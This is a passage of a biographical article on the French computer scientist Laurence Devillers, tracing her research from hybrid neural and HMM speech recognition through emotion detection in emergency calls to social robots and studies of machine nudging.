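# Laurence Devillers: a career from speech recognition to the ethics of conversational machines

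## Training and neural speech recognition, 1981 to 1994

Laurence Devillers (born 1962) is a French computer scientist who studies spoken interaction between people and machines. She is professor of artificial intelligence at Sorbonne Université in Paris and a researcher at LISN, a laboratory of the CNRS (France's national research organisation) in Orsay. Polytechnique Insights' profile *Laurence Devillers* also lists a research chair on affective interaction between humans and machines. She first worked on speech recognition, the conversion of a voice recording into words, and later on dialogue systems, emotion in the voice and the ethics of talking machines.

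### From mathematics to phonetics

Devillers took a baccalaureate in mathematics and physics in 1981 at the Lycée Lakanal in Sceaux. According to Sorbonne University's portrait *Laurence Devillers*, she then studied computer science at the Sorbonne, along with a degree course that included linguistics. She imagined a career designing objects and places by computer simulation. One course during her DEA, the postgraduate diploma that then preceded a French doctorate, changed her plans. The course, at the university of Paris-Sud in Orsay (now part of Paris-Saclay), covered phonetics, language modelling and the reading of spectrograms, which show how the energy in a voice is spread across frequencies over time. Its teacher, Jean-Sylvain Liénard, was then director of the LIMSI laboratory, where Devillers went on to write her doctorate.

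LIMSI stood for Laboratoire d'informatique pour la mécanique et les sciences de l'ingénieur. Mariani, its director in the early 1990s, described the laboratory in *Spoken Language Processing in the Framework of Human-Machine Communication at LIMSI*. It had about 180 staff in 1991. One department covered mechanical and chemical engineering, and the other, with about 100 people, covered human-machine communication. Liénard had started the speech work in 1968. By 1991 the speech researchers shared their department with a group on language and cognition and another on vision, gesture and robotics.

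French spelling shows why the engineers needed linguists. Many endings are silent, including the -s of plural nouns and the -nt of plural verbs, so even a perfect transcription of the sounds does not determine the words. Mariani reported that a string of nine phonemes (the basic sound units of a language) can correspond to more than 32,000 combinations of word boundaries and spellings. Choosing among them requires a model of grammar. In another LIMSI project, a dialogue system for training air traffic controllers, researchers added predictions based on the previous step of the dialogue and automatic correction of the recognised sentence. The share of sentences interpreted correctly rose from 68% to 96.5% in a test with six speakers. The exchange between fields also went the other way, since the same statistical models and neural networks were used for speech, text and images.

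LIMSI merged with a neighbouring computer science laboratory in January 2021 to form LISN, the Interdisciplinary Laboratory for Digital Sciences. Biographies of Devillers often use the new name even for the years before the merger.

### How a hidden Markov model recognises speech

Around 1990 most speech recognisers relied on the hidden Markov model, or HMM. Such a recogniser cuts the recording into frames of about a hundredth of a second and reduces each frame to a short list of numbers that describe its sound. Each phoneme has a small model, typically a chain of three states that correspond roughly to its beginning, middle and end. Transition probabilities give the chance of staying in a state for another frame or moving to the next, which allows for fast and slow speakers. Emission probabilities give the chance that a state produces a given frame. The states are "hidden" because the recogniser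 observes only the frames.

A pronunciation dictionary chains phoneme models into words, and a grammar chains words into sentences. Every possible sentence is then a path through one very large network of states, and recognition means finding the most probable path for the recording at hand. There are far too many paths to try one by one. The Viterbi algorithm gets round this by moving through the recording frame by frame and keeping, for each state, only the best path that ends there:

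δₜ(j) = bⱼ(xₜ) × maxᵢ [ δₜ₋₁(i) × aᵢⱼ ]

Here δₜ(j) is the score of the best path ending in state j at frame t, aᵢⱼ is the probability of moving from state i to state j, and bⱼ(xₜ) is the probability that state j emits the frame xₜ. Suppose two paths lead into the same state, one with a score of 0.02 and a transition probability of 0.6, the other with 0.05 and 0.2. The products are 0.012 and 0.010, so the algorithm keeps the first path, discards the second and multiplies 0.012 by the emission probability. At the last frame it takes the highest score and traces that path back to recover the words.

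Engineers estimate the probabilities from recordings whose text they already know. The usual training method is maximum likelihood estimation, which adjusts each phoneme's model until the training examples of that phoneme are as probable as possible under it. But the model of /b/ is fitted only to examples of /b/, so nothing in the procedure trains it to distinguish /b/ from /p/. The basic HMM also scores each frame separately once the state is fixed, although neighbouring frames of speech depend heavily on one another.

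### What the time-delay network added

Waibel, Hanazawa and colleagues (1989), in *Phoneme Recognition Using Time-Delay Neural Networks*, addressed both problems with a different device, the time-delay neural network (TDNN). It takes in several successive frames at once and applies the same weights at every position along the recording. Some sounds differ mainly in timing. For example, /b/ and /p/ differ in how soon the vocal cords start to vibrate after the lips open. A TDNN can detect such a pattern even if it comes slightly early or late. Its three layers of simple units learn to distinguish sounds by backpropagation, which works backwards from each error to correct the weights. However, the TDNN has no dictionary, no grammar and no means of assembling phonemes of varying length into a sentence. The HMM has all three, so it made sense to combine them.

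Research groups combined neural networks and HMMs in different ways. Renals, Morgan and colleagues used networks to estimate probabilities inside an HMM (*Connectionist Probability Estimators in HMM Speech Recognition*, 1994). Haffner and Waibel instead built the alignment search into the network (*Multi-State Time Delay Neural Networks for Continuous Speech Recognition*). Devillers worked on the problem with Christian Dugast of the Philips research laboratory in Aachen, and their approach changed over three years.

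The collaboration fitted LIMSI's programme. According to Sorbonne University, the thesis began in European projects. Mariani described one European project, Polyglot, which aimed to develop dictation and speech synthesis in seven languages and tested TDNN-HMM combinations. LIMSI also had a contract with Philips's French laboratory on continuous speech recognition, which is harder because people do not pause between words.

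Devillers and Dugast ran their tests on Resource Management, a collection of read English sentences about naval ships with a vocabulary of about a thousand words. The US defence research agency DARPA had sponsored it as a common benchmark. They used the speaker-dependent part, where the recogniser trains on the voice of the person it will later transcribe, which is much easier than recognising unfamiliar voices.

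In *Comparison of continuous mixture densities and TDNN in a viterbi-framework*, Devillers and Dugast (1991) questioned the hybrids' good reputation, because earlier ones had beaten only basic HMMs, which used a single fixed set of typical sounds and made no allowance for how neighbouring phonemes affect each other. They compared their own hybrid with a stronger, continuous HMM. They also found that the network became worse at separating sounds as the task grew harder, so they divided the work between two levels. The first distinguishes broad classes of phonemes, and the second has a small network for each class that distinguishes the phonemes within it. For example, if the first level gives the nasal consonants a score of 0.8 and the nasal network gives /m/ a score of 0.7, then /m/ gets 0.56 overall. The small networks did well at their own tasks. Devillers and Dugast tried merging them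 into one large network with further training, and also tried connecting the hierarchy directly to the HMM.

A year later, Dugast and Devillers (1992), in *Incorporating acoustic-phonetic knowledge in hybrid TDNN/HMM frameworks*, turned the hierarchy into a tree that followed phonetic categories, which offered a way to add networks for phonemes in particular contexts. The network still served as a preprocessing step for the HMM. For one speaker in the database, the system had a word error rate of 21.3% without a grammar and 4.6% with one. Word error rate is the number of words a recogniser gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. The grammar lists which words may follow which, reducing the choice at each step from about a thousand words to the equivalent of 60 equally likely ones. It removed more than three-quarters of the errors, a much larger effect than any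 the pair would get from the networks.

In the interview with Sorbonne University, Devillers later described the systems of this period as recognising speech "without any linguistic knowledge". That is true of the learning inside each network, but the branches of the tree came from phonetics.

### Two kinds of error

In *Combination of training criteria to improve continuous speech recognition* (1993), Devillers and Dugast presented the idea that produced the best-known result. They ran a complete HMM and the hierarchy of TDNNs together and added their weighted scores during recognition, instead of feeding the network's output into the HMM as a preprocessed signal.

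The reason for combining an HMM with a neural network is that they learn differently. Maximum likelihood training fits the HMM to the typical shape of each sound. Training the network reduces the mean squared error between its outputs and their targets, which are 1 for the correct phoneme and 0 for the others. Each example of /b/ therefore both raises the output for /b/ and lowers the one for /p/. An HMM trained in the usual way can describe two similar sounds well and still confuse them, while a network can separate them cleanly on the training recordings but fail on a pronunciation unlike any of those.

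In a made-up example, a speaker says /m/, but the HMM wrongly favors /n/, with scores of 0.45 for /m/ and 0.55 for /n/. The network scores them 0.70 and 0.30, so the averages are 0.575 and 0.425, and the combined system chooses /m/. If the network instead wrongly favors /n/, with 0.40 for /m/ and 0.60 for /n/, HMM scores of 0.80 and 0.20 correct the error. Averaging does not help when both models make the same mistake. In their experiments, Devillers and Dugast measured an improvement of 15% to 20% over the state-of-the-art HMMs of the time.

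Xavier Aubert joined them for the fullest account, *Combining TDNN and HMM in a hybrid system for improved continuous-speech recognition* (Dugast, Devillers and Aubert, 1994), published in the *IEEE Transactions on Speech and Audio Processing*. They conceded that, in theory, either criterion should lead to the same word error rate with enough training data. In practice there is never enough, so each criterion captures something the other misses. The combined system had a word error rate 15% lower than the Philips team's own best HMM, with only 10% more parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The network was not very accurate on its own, but a weak recogniser can still improve a strong one if it makes different errors. Larger models often make fewer errors simply because they are larger, but a 10% increase in size is unlikely to explain much of the gain.

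The 15% is a relative reduction. If the HMM alone makes 100 errors in a text of 1,000 words, the combined system makes 85, and the word error rate falls from 10% to 8.5%.

The researchers divided the training into subsets of phonemes partly so that they could train networks for a large vocabulary on the Unix workstations of the day. In *Hybrid system combining expert-TDNNs and HMMs for continuous speech recognition*, Devillers and Dugast (1994) took specialisation further by training small networks on the sounds that recognisers tend to confuse. The reduction was again 15%, on three speakers. That is a small sample, and all of these results concern recognisers that had already trained on the speaker's voice. Devillers and Dugast discussed how to extend the method to unfamiliar speakers, as a telephone service needs.

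The principle outlasted the particular networks. In *Revisiting Hybrid and GMM-HMM System Combination Techniques*, Swietojanski, Ghoshal and Renals (2013) cited the 1994 article among the early work on combining the two kinds of model, and tested the approach again with much deeper networks on recordings of TED talks. Averaging the scores of a neural and a conventional system cut errors by up to 8%. The benefit shrank when both systems used features adapted to the speaker in the same way, and in one test it disappeared. The 1993 argument would predict this, because systems with more in common make fewer separate mistakes that can cancel out.

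### The doctorate and its supervisor

Devillers defended her thesis, *Reconnaissance de parole continue avec un système hybride neuronal et markovien* ("Continuous speech recognition with a hybrid neural and Markovian system"), at Paris-Sud in November 1992. Sorbonne University names Liénard as her supervisor, but other biographical information online gives Alexander Waibel, the lead author of the TDNN paper. Her page in dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists the thesis under Karlsruhe University with the date 2024.

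The dblp entry cannot be right as it stands, because by 2024 Devillers had been a professor for over a decade, and Karlsruhe University had not existed under that name since 2009, when it became part of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. Waibel has long taught at Karlsruhe, so the two stray accounts may well have a common origin. The thesis relied on Waibel's invention, which could have led someone to assume that he supervised it, but this explanation is a guess.

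The evidence for Liénard is much stronger. The Sorbonne portrait draws on an interview with Devillers and explains that the two met through the DEA course. Liénard had founded speech research at LIMSI, the laboratory on the Paris-Sud campus where she did the work. VIAF's *Devillers, Laurence* record, which pools the files of national libraries, gives the thesis title in French and English but no supervisor, university or date. A French thesis normally names its supervisor and jury on the title page, but none of these sources reproduces that page. Waibel could have had some part in the examination without being the supervisor. On present evidence, Liénard supervised the thesis, and the listing of Karlsruhe is a cataloguing error.

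After the defence, Devillers worked for a time on a system for learning French at the Paris branch of the Stanford Research Institute, an American contract research organisation. By April 1994, when she and Dugast presented their specialised networks at a conference in Adelaide, she was again affiliated with LIMSI. Research contracts there led to a permanent university post the following year.

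## Dialogue systems and emotion in the voice at LIMSI, from 1995

In 1995 Devillers became an associate professor at Paris-Sud. Her research at LIMSI moved from transcribing sentences to building systems that could answer them. According to Sorbonne University, she developed dialogue systems, notably for the SNCF, the French national railway.

### A telephone service for train times

Her best documented dialogue system is RailTel, which gave train times in French over the telephone. It was part of a European project that held field trials of three prototype services in six countries (Billi and Lamel, 1997). Devillers worked on the LIMSI prototype with Lori Lamel, Samir Bennacef, Sophie Rosset and Jean-Luc Gauvain, among others.

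A telephone service has to do everything by voice. A recogniser turns the caller's speech into words, and a second component picks out the facts needed for a timetable search, such as the departure station, destination, date and time. The dialogue manager asks the caller for any missing facts and searches the database once it has enough. A last component puts the result into a spoken sentence.

*The LIMSI RailTel System* (Lamel, Bennacef and colleagues, 1997) describes a mixed-initiative dialogue, in which callers can give any information at any time, rather than the simpler method of asking fixed questions in a fixed order. A regular user might ask for a train from Paris to Lyon tomorrow at about eight, giving the origin, destination, date and time at once. A new user might mention only Lyon, and the system would then take the lead and ask where the journey starts. This freedom makes recognition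 harder, because the system cannot assume that the caller's next words will answer its last question.

For the field trial, 100 novices each called once, followed a set scenario and filled in a questionnaire. Lamel and colleagues found that 72% completed the scenario. With 100 calls, the margin of error is about nine percentage points. Most callers liked the prototype and were interested in using such a service, although none of them was planning a real train journey.

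In *Dialog in the RAILTEL telephone-based system*, Bennacef, Devillers and colleagues (1996) examined 100 dialogues from the trials and traced each error to its source, whether in recognition, understanding, the database search, later processing or dialogue management. They had to trace the errors because a failed call does not show which component failed. If the recogniser mistakes one station for another, the system can read out the wrong train even when every other component works correctly.

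### Real callers and actors

Devillers began to study emotion in the voice in 2000. This grew out of her work on spoken dialogue systems, since her early research on emotion was part of Amities, a European project to develop such systems for call centres. Callers are often annoyed or worried, and a transcript does not record their tone.

She and Ioana Vasilescu looked for signs of emotion in 100 real calls to a customer service centre. In *Prosodic cues for emotion characterization in real-life spoken dialogs*, Devillers and Vasilescu (2003) found that the most useful cues were two measures of pitch range, one over the whole sentence and the other over a shorter stretch. These helped to distinguish irritation and anxiety from a neutral attitude. Devillers and Vasilescu (2004) then tested the cues and the labelling scheme on a second corpus.

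Most emotion research at the time used actors. Every actor can speak the same sentence in every emotion, so differences in the voice cannot come from the words, and the researcher can record equal amounts of each emotion. But in *Real-life emotions detection with lexical and paralinguistic cues on human-human call center*, Devillers and Vidrascu (2006) argued that acting loses the context that gives rise to an emotion. Real events can also cause several emotions at once. For example, a caller with stomach pain may feel relief that help is coming. Laurence Vidrascu had already worked with Devillers on calls to a stock exchange service centre. *Annotation and Detection of Blended Emotions in Real Human-Human Dialogs* reported that some of those customers were angry because they were afraid of losing money.

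Devillers still saw some use for acted emotion. She worked with Chloé Clavel, Vasilescu and Ehrette on a 2004 database of scenes from fiction for detecting emotion in abnormal situations. Fear in real danger is hard to record, but films contain many portrayals of it. Devillers and Vidrascu thought that professional film actors could help researchers define a scale of naturalness, though they expected only exceptional actors to produce emotion that could be taken for real.

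The European network HUMAINE, coordinated by the psychologist Roddy Cowie of Queen's University Belfast, funded part of the work at LIMSI. As part of the network, Devillers and her colleagues developed a scheme for annotating real emotions, which records the main emotion, a secondary one and the context.

In 2006 she obtained her habilitation, the French qualification above the doctorate that allows a researcher to supervise doctoral theses. The French AI news site ActuIA gives its title as *Les émotions dans les interactions Homme-Machine : perception, détection et génération* ("Emotions in human-machine interaction: perception, detection and generation") and the university as Paris XI-Orsay, another name for Paris-Sud.

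### How the annotators labelled CEMO

The scheme's main test was CEMO, a corpus of calls to a French medical emergency centre. LIMSI obtained the recordings under an agreement with the public hospitals of Paris. CEMO contains 688 dialogues, totalling about 20 hours of speech and 262,000 words. Seven agents answered the calls, and the caller was either the patient or a relative, colleague or carer. About 30% of utterances carry an emotion, compared with 11% in the financial calls, where speakers tried harder to control themselves. The agreement protects callers' anonymity and forbids distribution of the corpus, so outside researchers cannot repeat the experiments on the same data.

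Two experts labelled the calls using 20 fine labels plus neutral. The labels fall into eight broad classes: fear, anger, sadness, hurt, surprise, relief, other positive emotions and neutral. "Fear" includes anxiety, stress and panic, and "anger" includes impatience. The fine labels capture shades of emotion, and grouping them provides enough examples of each class to train a classifier.

Each expert could give a segment two labels, a major and a minor one. In *Detection of real-life emotions in call centers*, Vidrascu and Devillers (2005) had used this method on an earlier 10-hour version of the corpus and found segments that mixed positive and negative emotions. When they excluded those segments, their classifier correctly separated positive from negative emotion in about 82% of cases, using only the voice.

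To keep the mixtures of emotions, the researchers combined the experts' choices into a "soft vector", a list of emotions with a weight for each. Suppose a major label counts 2 and a minor label 1. If one expert marks fear as major and sadness as minor, and the other marks only fear, as major, then fear gets 4 of the 5 points and sadness gets 1, so the weights are 0.8 and 0.2.

Cohen's kappa measures how far two annotators agree beyond what chance would produce:

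κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of segments on which the annotators agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Devillers and Vidrascu obtained 0.57 for callers and 0.35 for agents. Most of the confusion was between neutral and some emotion.

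The kappa of 0.35 for agents understates how often the experts agreed. About 89% of agents' segments were neutral, so two annotators labelling at random would already agree about 80% of the time, and a kappa of 0.35 corresponds to agreement on roughly 87% of segments. The same rough calculation for callers, 68% of whose segments were neutral, gives about 79%. The experts probably agreed more often about agents than about callers, but mostly on neutral segments, and they had trouble agreeing on the few emotions that agents showed.

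As a further check, annotators relabelled small sets of dialogues about a month apart and gave the same answer for about 85% of utterances. In a separate listening test, other people also heard mixtures of emotions in the recordings. Both results support the labels as a record of what listeners perceive, but they cannot show what a caller felt.

### Words and voice in the 2006 study

Devillers and Vidrascu then asked whether callers' words or their voices revealed more about their emotions. They kept only utterances with a single emotion, in four classes: anger, fear, relief and sadness. They trained on 1,618 utterances from 501 speakers and tested on 640 from 179 others.

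The word model compares how common each word is in utterances with a given emotion and in the training data as a whole. For an utterance of L words, the score for emotion E is

score(E) = (1/L) × Σ log { [λP(w|E) + (1 − λ)P(w)] / P(w) }

where the sum runs over the words w, P(w|E) is a word's frequency in utterances with that emotion, P(w) is its overall frequency and λ is 0.75. The emotion with the highest score wins. Suppose "merci" makes up 3% of the words in relieved utterances and 0.5% overall. The ratio inside the logarithm is 4.75, which counts in favour of relief. A word that never occurred with relief in training has a ratio of 0.25, which counts against relief but does not rule it out. Without the mixing, the ratio would be zero, and a single unfamiliar word could veto an emotion.

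This model identified 78% of the test utterances correctly. Reducing words to their stems raised the score from 67%, because different forms of the same verb then counted together.

For the voice model, the researchers measured about a hundred paralinguistic cues, or features of how something is said, including pitch, energy, speaking rate, silences, the French hesitation "euh", laughter and crying. A support vector machine, a classifier that separates classes by the widest possible gap, was right about 60% of the time. Neither model would have worked on a live call as it stood, because the word model used manual transcripts and some of the voice cues, such as crying and hesitations, came from marks that human transcribers had made.

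The 60% needs care for another reason. Fear accounted for 384 of the 640 test utterances, so a program that always answered "fear" would also score 60%. A fairer measure computes the share of correct answers for each class separately and then averages the four:

unweighted accuracy = (recall₁ + recall₂ + … + recallₙ) / n

Recall is the share of a class's examples that the classifier finds. The program that always answers "fear" has a recall of 100% for fear and zero for the other classes, an average of 25%. Average recall was 67% for the word model and about 55% for the voice model, so both had learned something. The choice of measure can also change which settings look best. When the researchers raised λ to 0.85, the overall score rose from 78% to 80%, but average recall fell from 67% to 65%.

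The abstract lists the word model's scores as about 90% for relief and 86% for fear, but the results table has them the other way round. The table must be right, because its figures give the reported total of 78%, while those in the abstract would give about 76.5%.

The word-based model identified 59% of angry utterances but only 34% of sad ones, while the voice model identified 39% of angry utterances and 57% of sad ones. Callers expressed relief in set phrases such as "thanks", but conveyed sadness more through tone and sentence structure. Devillers and Vidrascu proposed combining the two models, much as Devillers had combined two kinds of speech recogniser in her thesis work.

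Laboratories at the time each chose their own voice measurements, which made results hard to compare. Devillers later helped set a common standard, the Geneva Minimalistic Acoustic Parameter Set, or GeMAPS. Florian Eyben led the 2016 article that introduced it, and Devillers was one of its eleven authors, along with Klaus Scherer, Björn Schuller and Shrikanth Narayanan. The basic set has 62 parameters, which summarise pitch, loudness, voice quality, the distribution of energy across frequencies and the timing of speech. An extended version has 88. The authors chose measurements that earlier studies had found useful, that software could extract automatically and that had a theoretical link to how emotion changes the voice.

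### CEMO and deep learning, 2021 to 2024

Théo Deschamps-Berger returned to CEMO in a doctorate that Devillers and Lamel supervised. The aim was a display that would show emergency agents a caller's emotional state during the call. In *End-to-End Speech Emotion Recognition*, Deschamps-Berger, Lamel and Devillers (2021) trained a neural network on spectrograms instead of on a list of chosen features. One part of the network detected short patterns in the sound, and another processed the sequence forwards and backwards.

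They trained and tested the same design on CEMO and on IEMOCAP, a widely used American corpus in which ten actors perform dialogues. They reached an unweighted accuracy of 63% over four classes on IEMOCAP, using only its improvised scenes, and 45.6% on CEMO.

The gap cannot be attributed only to the difference between real and acted emotion, because the corpora also differed in other ways. CEMO segments lasted 1.7 seconds on average, compared with 4.4 seconds for IEMOCAP. CEMO consisted of telephone audio from 485 callers, most of whom expressed only some of the emotions, while every IEMOCAP actor expressed all four. The corpora were also in different languages, and CEMO included fear where IEMOCAP included sadness. When the researchers reduced the task to distinguishing anger from neutral speech, the scores were much closer, at 76.9% for CEMO and 81.1% for IEMOCAP.

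Two years later, in *Exploring Attention Mechanisms for Multimodal Emotion Recognition in an Emergency Call Center Corpus*, Deschamps-Berger, Lamel and Devillers (2023) started from a speech model trained on 3,000 hours of French and a language model trained on 71 gigabytes of French text. They then fine-tuned both models, continuing their training on labelled CEMO segments. Speech alone gave 75.4%, text alone 70.1% and the two together 79.4%.

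The best system used cross-attention, which weights each stretch of sound according to the words, and the words according to the sound. Averaging the two models' scores gave 79.0%, so most of the benefit came from having both sources, and cross-attention added little. Combining words and sound helped most with anger, where recall rose from about 72% for speech alone to 82%.

The results since 2006 do not form a single line of progress:

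| Year | Study | Input | Classes | Unweighted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Devillers and Vidrascu | Words | Anger, fear, relief, sadness | 67% |
| 2006 | Devillers and Vidrascu | Voice | Anger, fear, relief, sadness | about 55% |
| 2021 | Deschamps-Berger and colleagues | Voice | Anger, fear, positive, neutral | 45.6% |
| 2023 | Deschamps-Berger and colleagues | Voice and words | Anger, fear, positive, neutral | 79.4% |

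The scores in the table are not directly comparable. They fell between 2006 and 2021, but the 2006 study had no neutral class, and neutral speech was what human annotators most often confused with emotion. The 2023 study used the same four classes as in 2021 but a different selection of segments, with 1,056 per class, on which the annotators had agreed. Larger pretrained models probably explain much of the rise from 45.6%, but measuring their effect would require running both systems on the same segments.

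Callers were rarely angry, so the researchers added annoyed or impatient agents to the anger class. In *Multiscale Contextual Learning for Speech Emotion Recognition in Emergency Call Center Conversations*, Deschamps-Berger, Lamel and Devillers (2023) counted only 417 angry segments from callers in the whole corpus. At least 639 of the 1,056 segments in the class must therefore have come from agents, and only six agents sounded angry. If the other classes contained only callers, a model could score well on anger by recognising how agents talk. Testing on new speakers reduces this risk but does not remove it, and the researchers mentioned a possible bias.

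Descriptions of the corpus also vary. The kappa for callers is 0.57 in the 2006 paper, 0.61 in 2021 and 0.54 in 2023. The neutral share of callers' segments is 68% in 2006, 78% in the 2021 selection and 41% in 2023. Different selections may explain some of this variation, but they are another reason not to read small differences between scores as progress.

In their 2023 work on context, Deschamps-Berger and colleagues tested whether earlier parts of a call help identify emotions. Emotions tend to persist, and after an angry turn, the next was angry 68% of the time. But adding the same speaker's previous turn raised the text model's score only from 70.1% to 71.7% and did not improve the speech model. They could give the speech model only about 6.5 seconds of sound at a time, which left little room for context.

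In 2024 Devillers, Deschamps-Berger and Lamel reported 56.7% accuracy from audio on fear, neutral, positive and sadness, again using only segments without mixed emotions. This was better than classifiers built on hand-chosen voice features but far below the 2023 figures. Sadness had replaced anger in the set of categories, and the 2006 models had tended to confuse sadness with fear. Deschamps-Berger completed the thesis, *Social Emotion Recognition with multimodal deep learning architecture in emergency call centers*, the same year, with funding from Devillers's HUMAAINE chair, which is separate from the earlier HUMAINE network, and then joined a company that makes customer service software. The CEMO papers on the CV stop in 2024.

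For *End-to-End Continuous Speech Emotion Recognition in Real-life Customer Service Call Center* (2023), Devillers and Feng had meanwhile asked annotators to record continuously how a conversation's emotion rose and fell, instead of choosing a label for each segment. The three available scales covered how pleasant the emotion was, how intense it was, and how much in control the speaker seemed. Annotators found it difficult to judge all three at once.

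Mixed emotions remain difficult for much larger models. *VoxEmo*, a 2026 benchmark for language models that process speech, covers 35 emotion corpora in 15 languages. *VoxEmo* criticised earlier benchmarks for ignoring the ambiguity of human emotion and added an evaluation that accounts for the distribution of annotators' answers. CEMO's soft vectors preserved the same kind of information from two annotators, but the main CEMO classifiers were trained only on segments with a single emotion.

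## Professor at the Sorbonne, from 2011: social robots and machine influence

In September 2011 Devillers became a professor at Paris-Sorbonne and kept her research in Orsay. The month comes from The Org, an online directory of professional profiles and a weak source, but the title page of a November 2012 thesis also lists her at both Paris-Sorbonne and LIMSI. CCNE, France's national ethics advisory committee, gives her full title as professor of computer science applied to the humanities and social sciences, which explains her post at a university of arts and humanities.

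French professors must both teach and do research. The university that employs them assigns their teaching, but they can do their research in a laboratory that belongs to another institution. LIMSI was a CNRS laboratory on the Paris-Sud campus. When Paris-Sud became part of Université Paris-Saclay, the new university took in the laboratories of national research organisations through agreements that list each one (Université Paris-Saclay, 2020). Devillers therefore works in a laboratory attached to Paris-Saclay but is not on that university's teaching staff.

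In January 2018, Paris-Sorbonne merged with Pierre and Marie Curie University, which taught science and medicine, to form Sorbonne Université. Devillers kept her professorship through the merger and still held it in June 2026, when she gave a keynote on emotional AI at a conference in Paris (Institut Louis Bachelier's *Looking Back at the 19th Conversations à Venir* (2026)).

Devillers had held a post at LIMSI, the laboratory later renamed LISN, since 1995. Sorbonne University's portrait of her gives 2012 as the year she joined it, after a year in the sociology department, but that date probably marks her return to a full research programme there.

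### Four robot projects

At LIMSI, Devillers led a team working on affective and social dimensions in spoken interaction. Her CNRS profile lists four robot projects, all of which needed a machine to respond to how people spoke as well as what they said.

ROMEO ran from 2009 to 2011 with money from a French government fund for industrial research. The project aimed to build a bigger version of Nao, the small humanoid robot that the French company Aldebaran makes. The new robot would play with children and help visually impaired people at home. Partners included Aldebaran, the Institut de la Vision in Paris and Voxler, a small audio company. Devillers's team supplied the module that recognised speakers and their emotions.

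Its successor, ROMEO2, was supported by the public investment bank Bpifrance and aimed to develop a humanoid assistant and companion for everyday life. Devillers and Marie Tahon co-wrote a 2014 overview of the project with 13 others, including Rodolphe Gelin of Aldebaran. dblp also lists several papers by the team from the same period on detecting smiles, laughter and attention in older people talking to a robot.

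In the ARMEN project, robotics engineers and rehabilitation doctors developed a robot to help elderly and disabled people stay in their own homes. The national research agency ANR funded the project under a health technology programme. Devillers and Clément Chastagnol worked on detecting emotion in patients' voices as they talked to an animated character.

The JOKER project, funded by the European scheme Chist-Era, was about humour. Its partners included Trinity College Dublin and universities in Istanbul, Mons and Le Mans. Devillers's team had already built a system for studying humour with the robot Nao, and in 2015 the team demonstrated Nao making jokes.

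The team studied laughter as a possible sign of engagement, or how involved a person is in a conversation. Soury and Devillers (2014), in *Smile and Laughter in Human-Machine Interaction*, recorded adults at a speech technology conference in Lyon while they played games with a machine that tried to make them laugh. The researchers related each person's smiles and laughs to personality traits and cultural background. People differ in how readily they laugh, so a raw count of laughs would partly reflect temperament. The study produced the recordings and a set of measures, but a usable engagement score remained its final goal.

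### From the telephone to the living room

The emergency calls in CEMO came from adults speaking by telephone. In *Analyse acoustique de la voix émotionnelle de locuteurs lors d'une interaction humain-robot*, Tahon (2012) studied what changes when the listener is a robot in the same room. Devillers and Claude Barras supervised the thesis, and most of the funding came from ROMEO.

Tahon helped to record 22 adults aged 28 to 80 in a demonstration flat at the Institut de la Vision, with the robot Nao as an assistant, and two groups of 12 children playing with Nao. Their emotions differed from those in the emergency calls. On average, 60% of an adult's segments were neutral, 14% showed joy and only 3% showed fear. In the first group of children, joy reached 21%. The adults' emotions were also hard to label. When annotators chose among seven classes, their agreement (kappa) was 0.28 for the adults,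 0.48 for the first group of children and 0.57 for the emergency callers. Tahon had expected this because adults tend to control themselves, unlike children at play.

The robot's module, SysRELL, had to work while people were talking. It ended each audio segment after 0.8 seconds of silence or 5 seconds of speech, and estimated whether the speaker was male or female. It then computed 144 measurements of pitch, energy, rhythm and timbre, adjusted them for the speaker's sex, and chose among neutral, anger, joy and sadness. The computation took 2.3 seconds on average, so with the silence included, the robot would have its answer about three seconds after the person stopped speaking, which is tolerable in a game but slow for a conversation.

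SysRELL identified the four emotions correctly 61.6% of the time on JEMO, a set of recordings in which adults acted emotions for a detection game. To see how well such models work on different recordings, Tahon trained on one set and tested on another, using three classes: positive, neutral and negative. The SysRELL model for these classes scored 66% on JEMO without adjustment for sex. A similar model, trained on JEMO and tested on the first group of children, had an unweighted accuracy of 46%, compared with 33% for guessing. Adjusting the measurements to the average of each set of recordings raised this to 57%. But a robot in a new home has no such average until it has listened for a while.

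In a room with a strong echo, SysRELL often mistook the speaker's sex, so it applied the wrong adjustment and then got the emotion wrong too. If the microphone was set too high, the system could classify everything as anger. Conditions were otherwise favourable, with a microphone clipped to the speaker's clothes and only one person talking at a time. Tahon concluded that building a recogniser that works well everywhere was close to impossible, and that designers should restrict the setting, the speakers or the emotions.

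### The HUMAAINE chair

From about 2016 Devillers turned to what machines might do with the emotions they detect. The HUMAAINE chair, which started in August 2020, funded this work with a grant of €595,084 for 48 months, according to ANR's *HUman-MAchine Affective INteraction & Ethics*. The programme combined affective computing, linguistics and language processing with behavioural economics. Fabrice Le Guel, Serge Pajak and Théo Marquis came from RITM, an economics laboratory at Paris-Saclay, and Gilles Adda and Ioana Vasilescu from LIMSI. Philosophers and theologians joined through the Collège des Bernardins, a Catholic research and cultural centre in Paris.

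The chair's main subject was the nudge, a way of presenting a choice that steers people towards one option without forbidding the others. The economist Richard Thaler and the lawyer Cass Sunstein popularised the term in 2008 with examples such as automatic enrolment in a pension scheme. Devillers wanted to know whether a talking machine could nudge people, particularly children and older people. The ANR summary, which she wrote, cites a June 2019 trial at a primary school in which a Pepper robot or a Google Home speaker nudged children more effectively than adults did.

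The 48 months ended in 2024, the year of the latest research papers in dblp's list of her work. A Polytechnique Insights profile that mentions events of 2026 still describes her as head of the chair, so she has kept the title, but there is no sign of a second grant.

### Can a machine change people's minds?

The chair's first experiment with adults took place over two days in December 2021. *Corpus Design for Studying Linguistic Nudges in Human-Computer Spoken Interactions* (Kalashnikova, Pajak and colleagues, 2022) reports on 49 French speakers recruited among visitors to the Collège des Bernardins. Each talked for about 15 minutes with a Pepper robot, a Google Home speaker or a woman from the research team. Hidden experimenters controlled both machines, which used the same synthetic voice.

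The conversation followed a script. The participant first rated, from 1 to 5, how willing they were to adopt five green habits: making cleaning products at home, carrying tote bags, buying an electric car, taking the train and replacing some meat. After some unrelated questions about the environment, they answered the same five questions again, each preceded by a short argument. For the electric car, the argument was either that maintenance costs are at least 25% lower or that the batteries are full of rare metals that are hard to recycle. Half the groups heard three favourable arguments and two unfavourable ones, and the other half heard the reverse. The researchers then subtracted the first rating from the second.

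Most changes were small. Averaging the published figures over the five habits, willingness rose by 0.14 points after a favourable argument and by 0.01 after an unfavourable one. Electric cars gave the clearest contrast:

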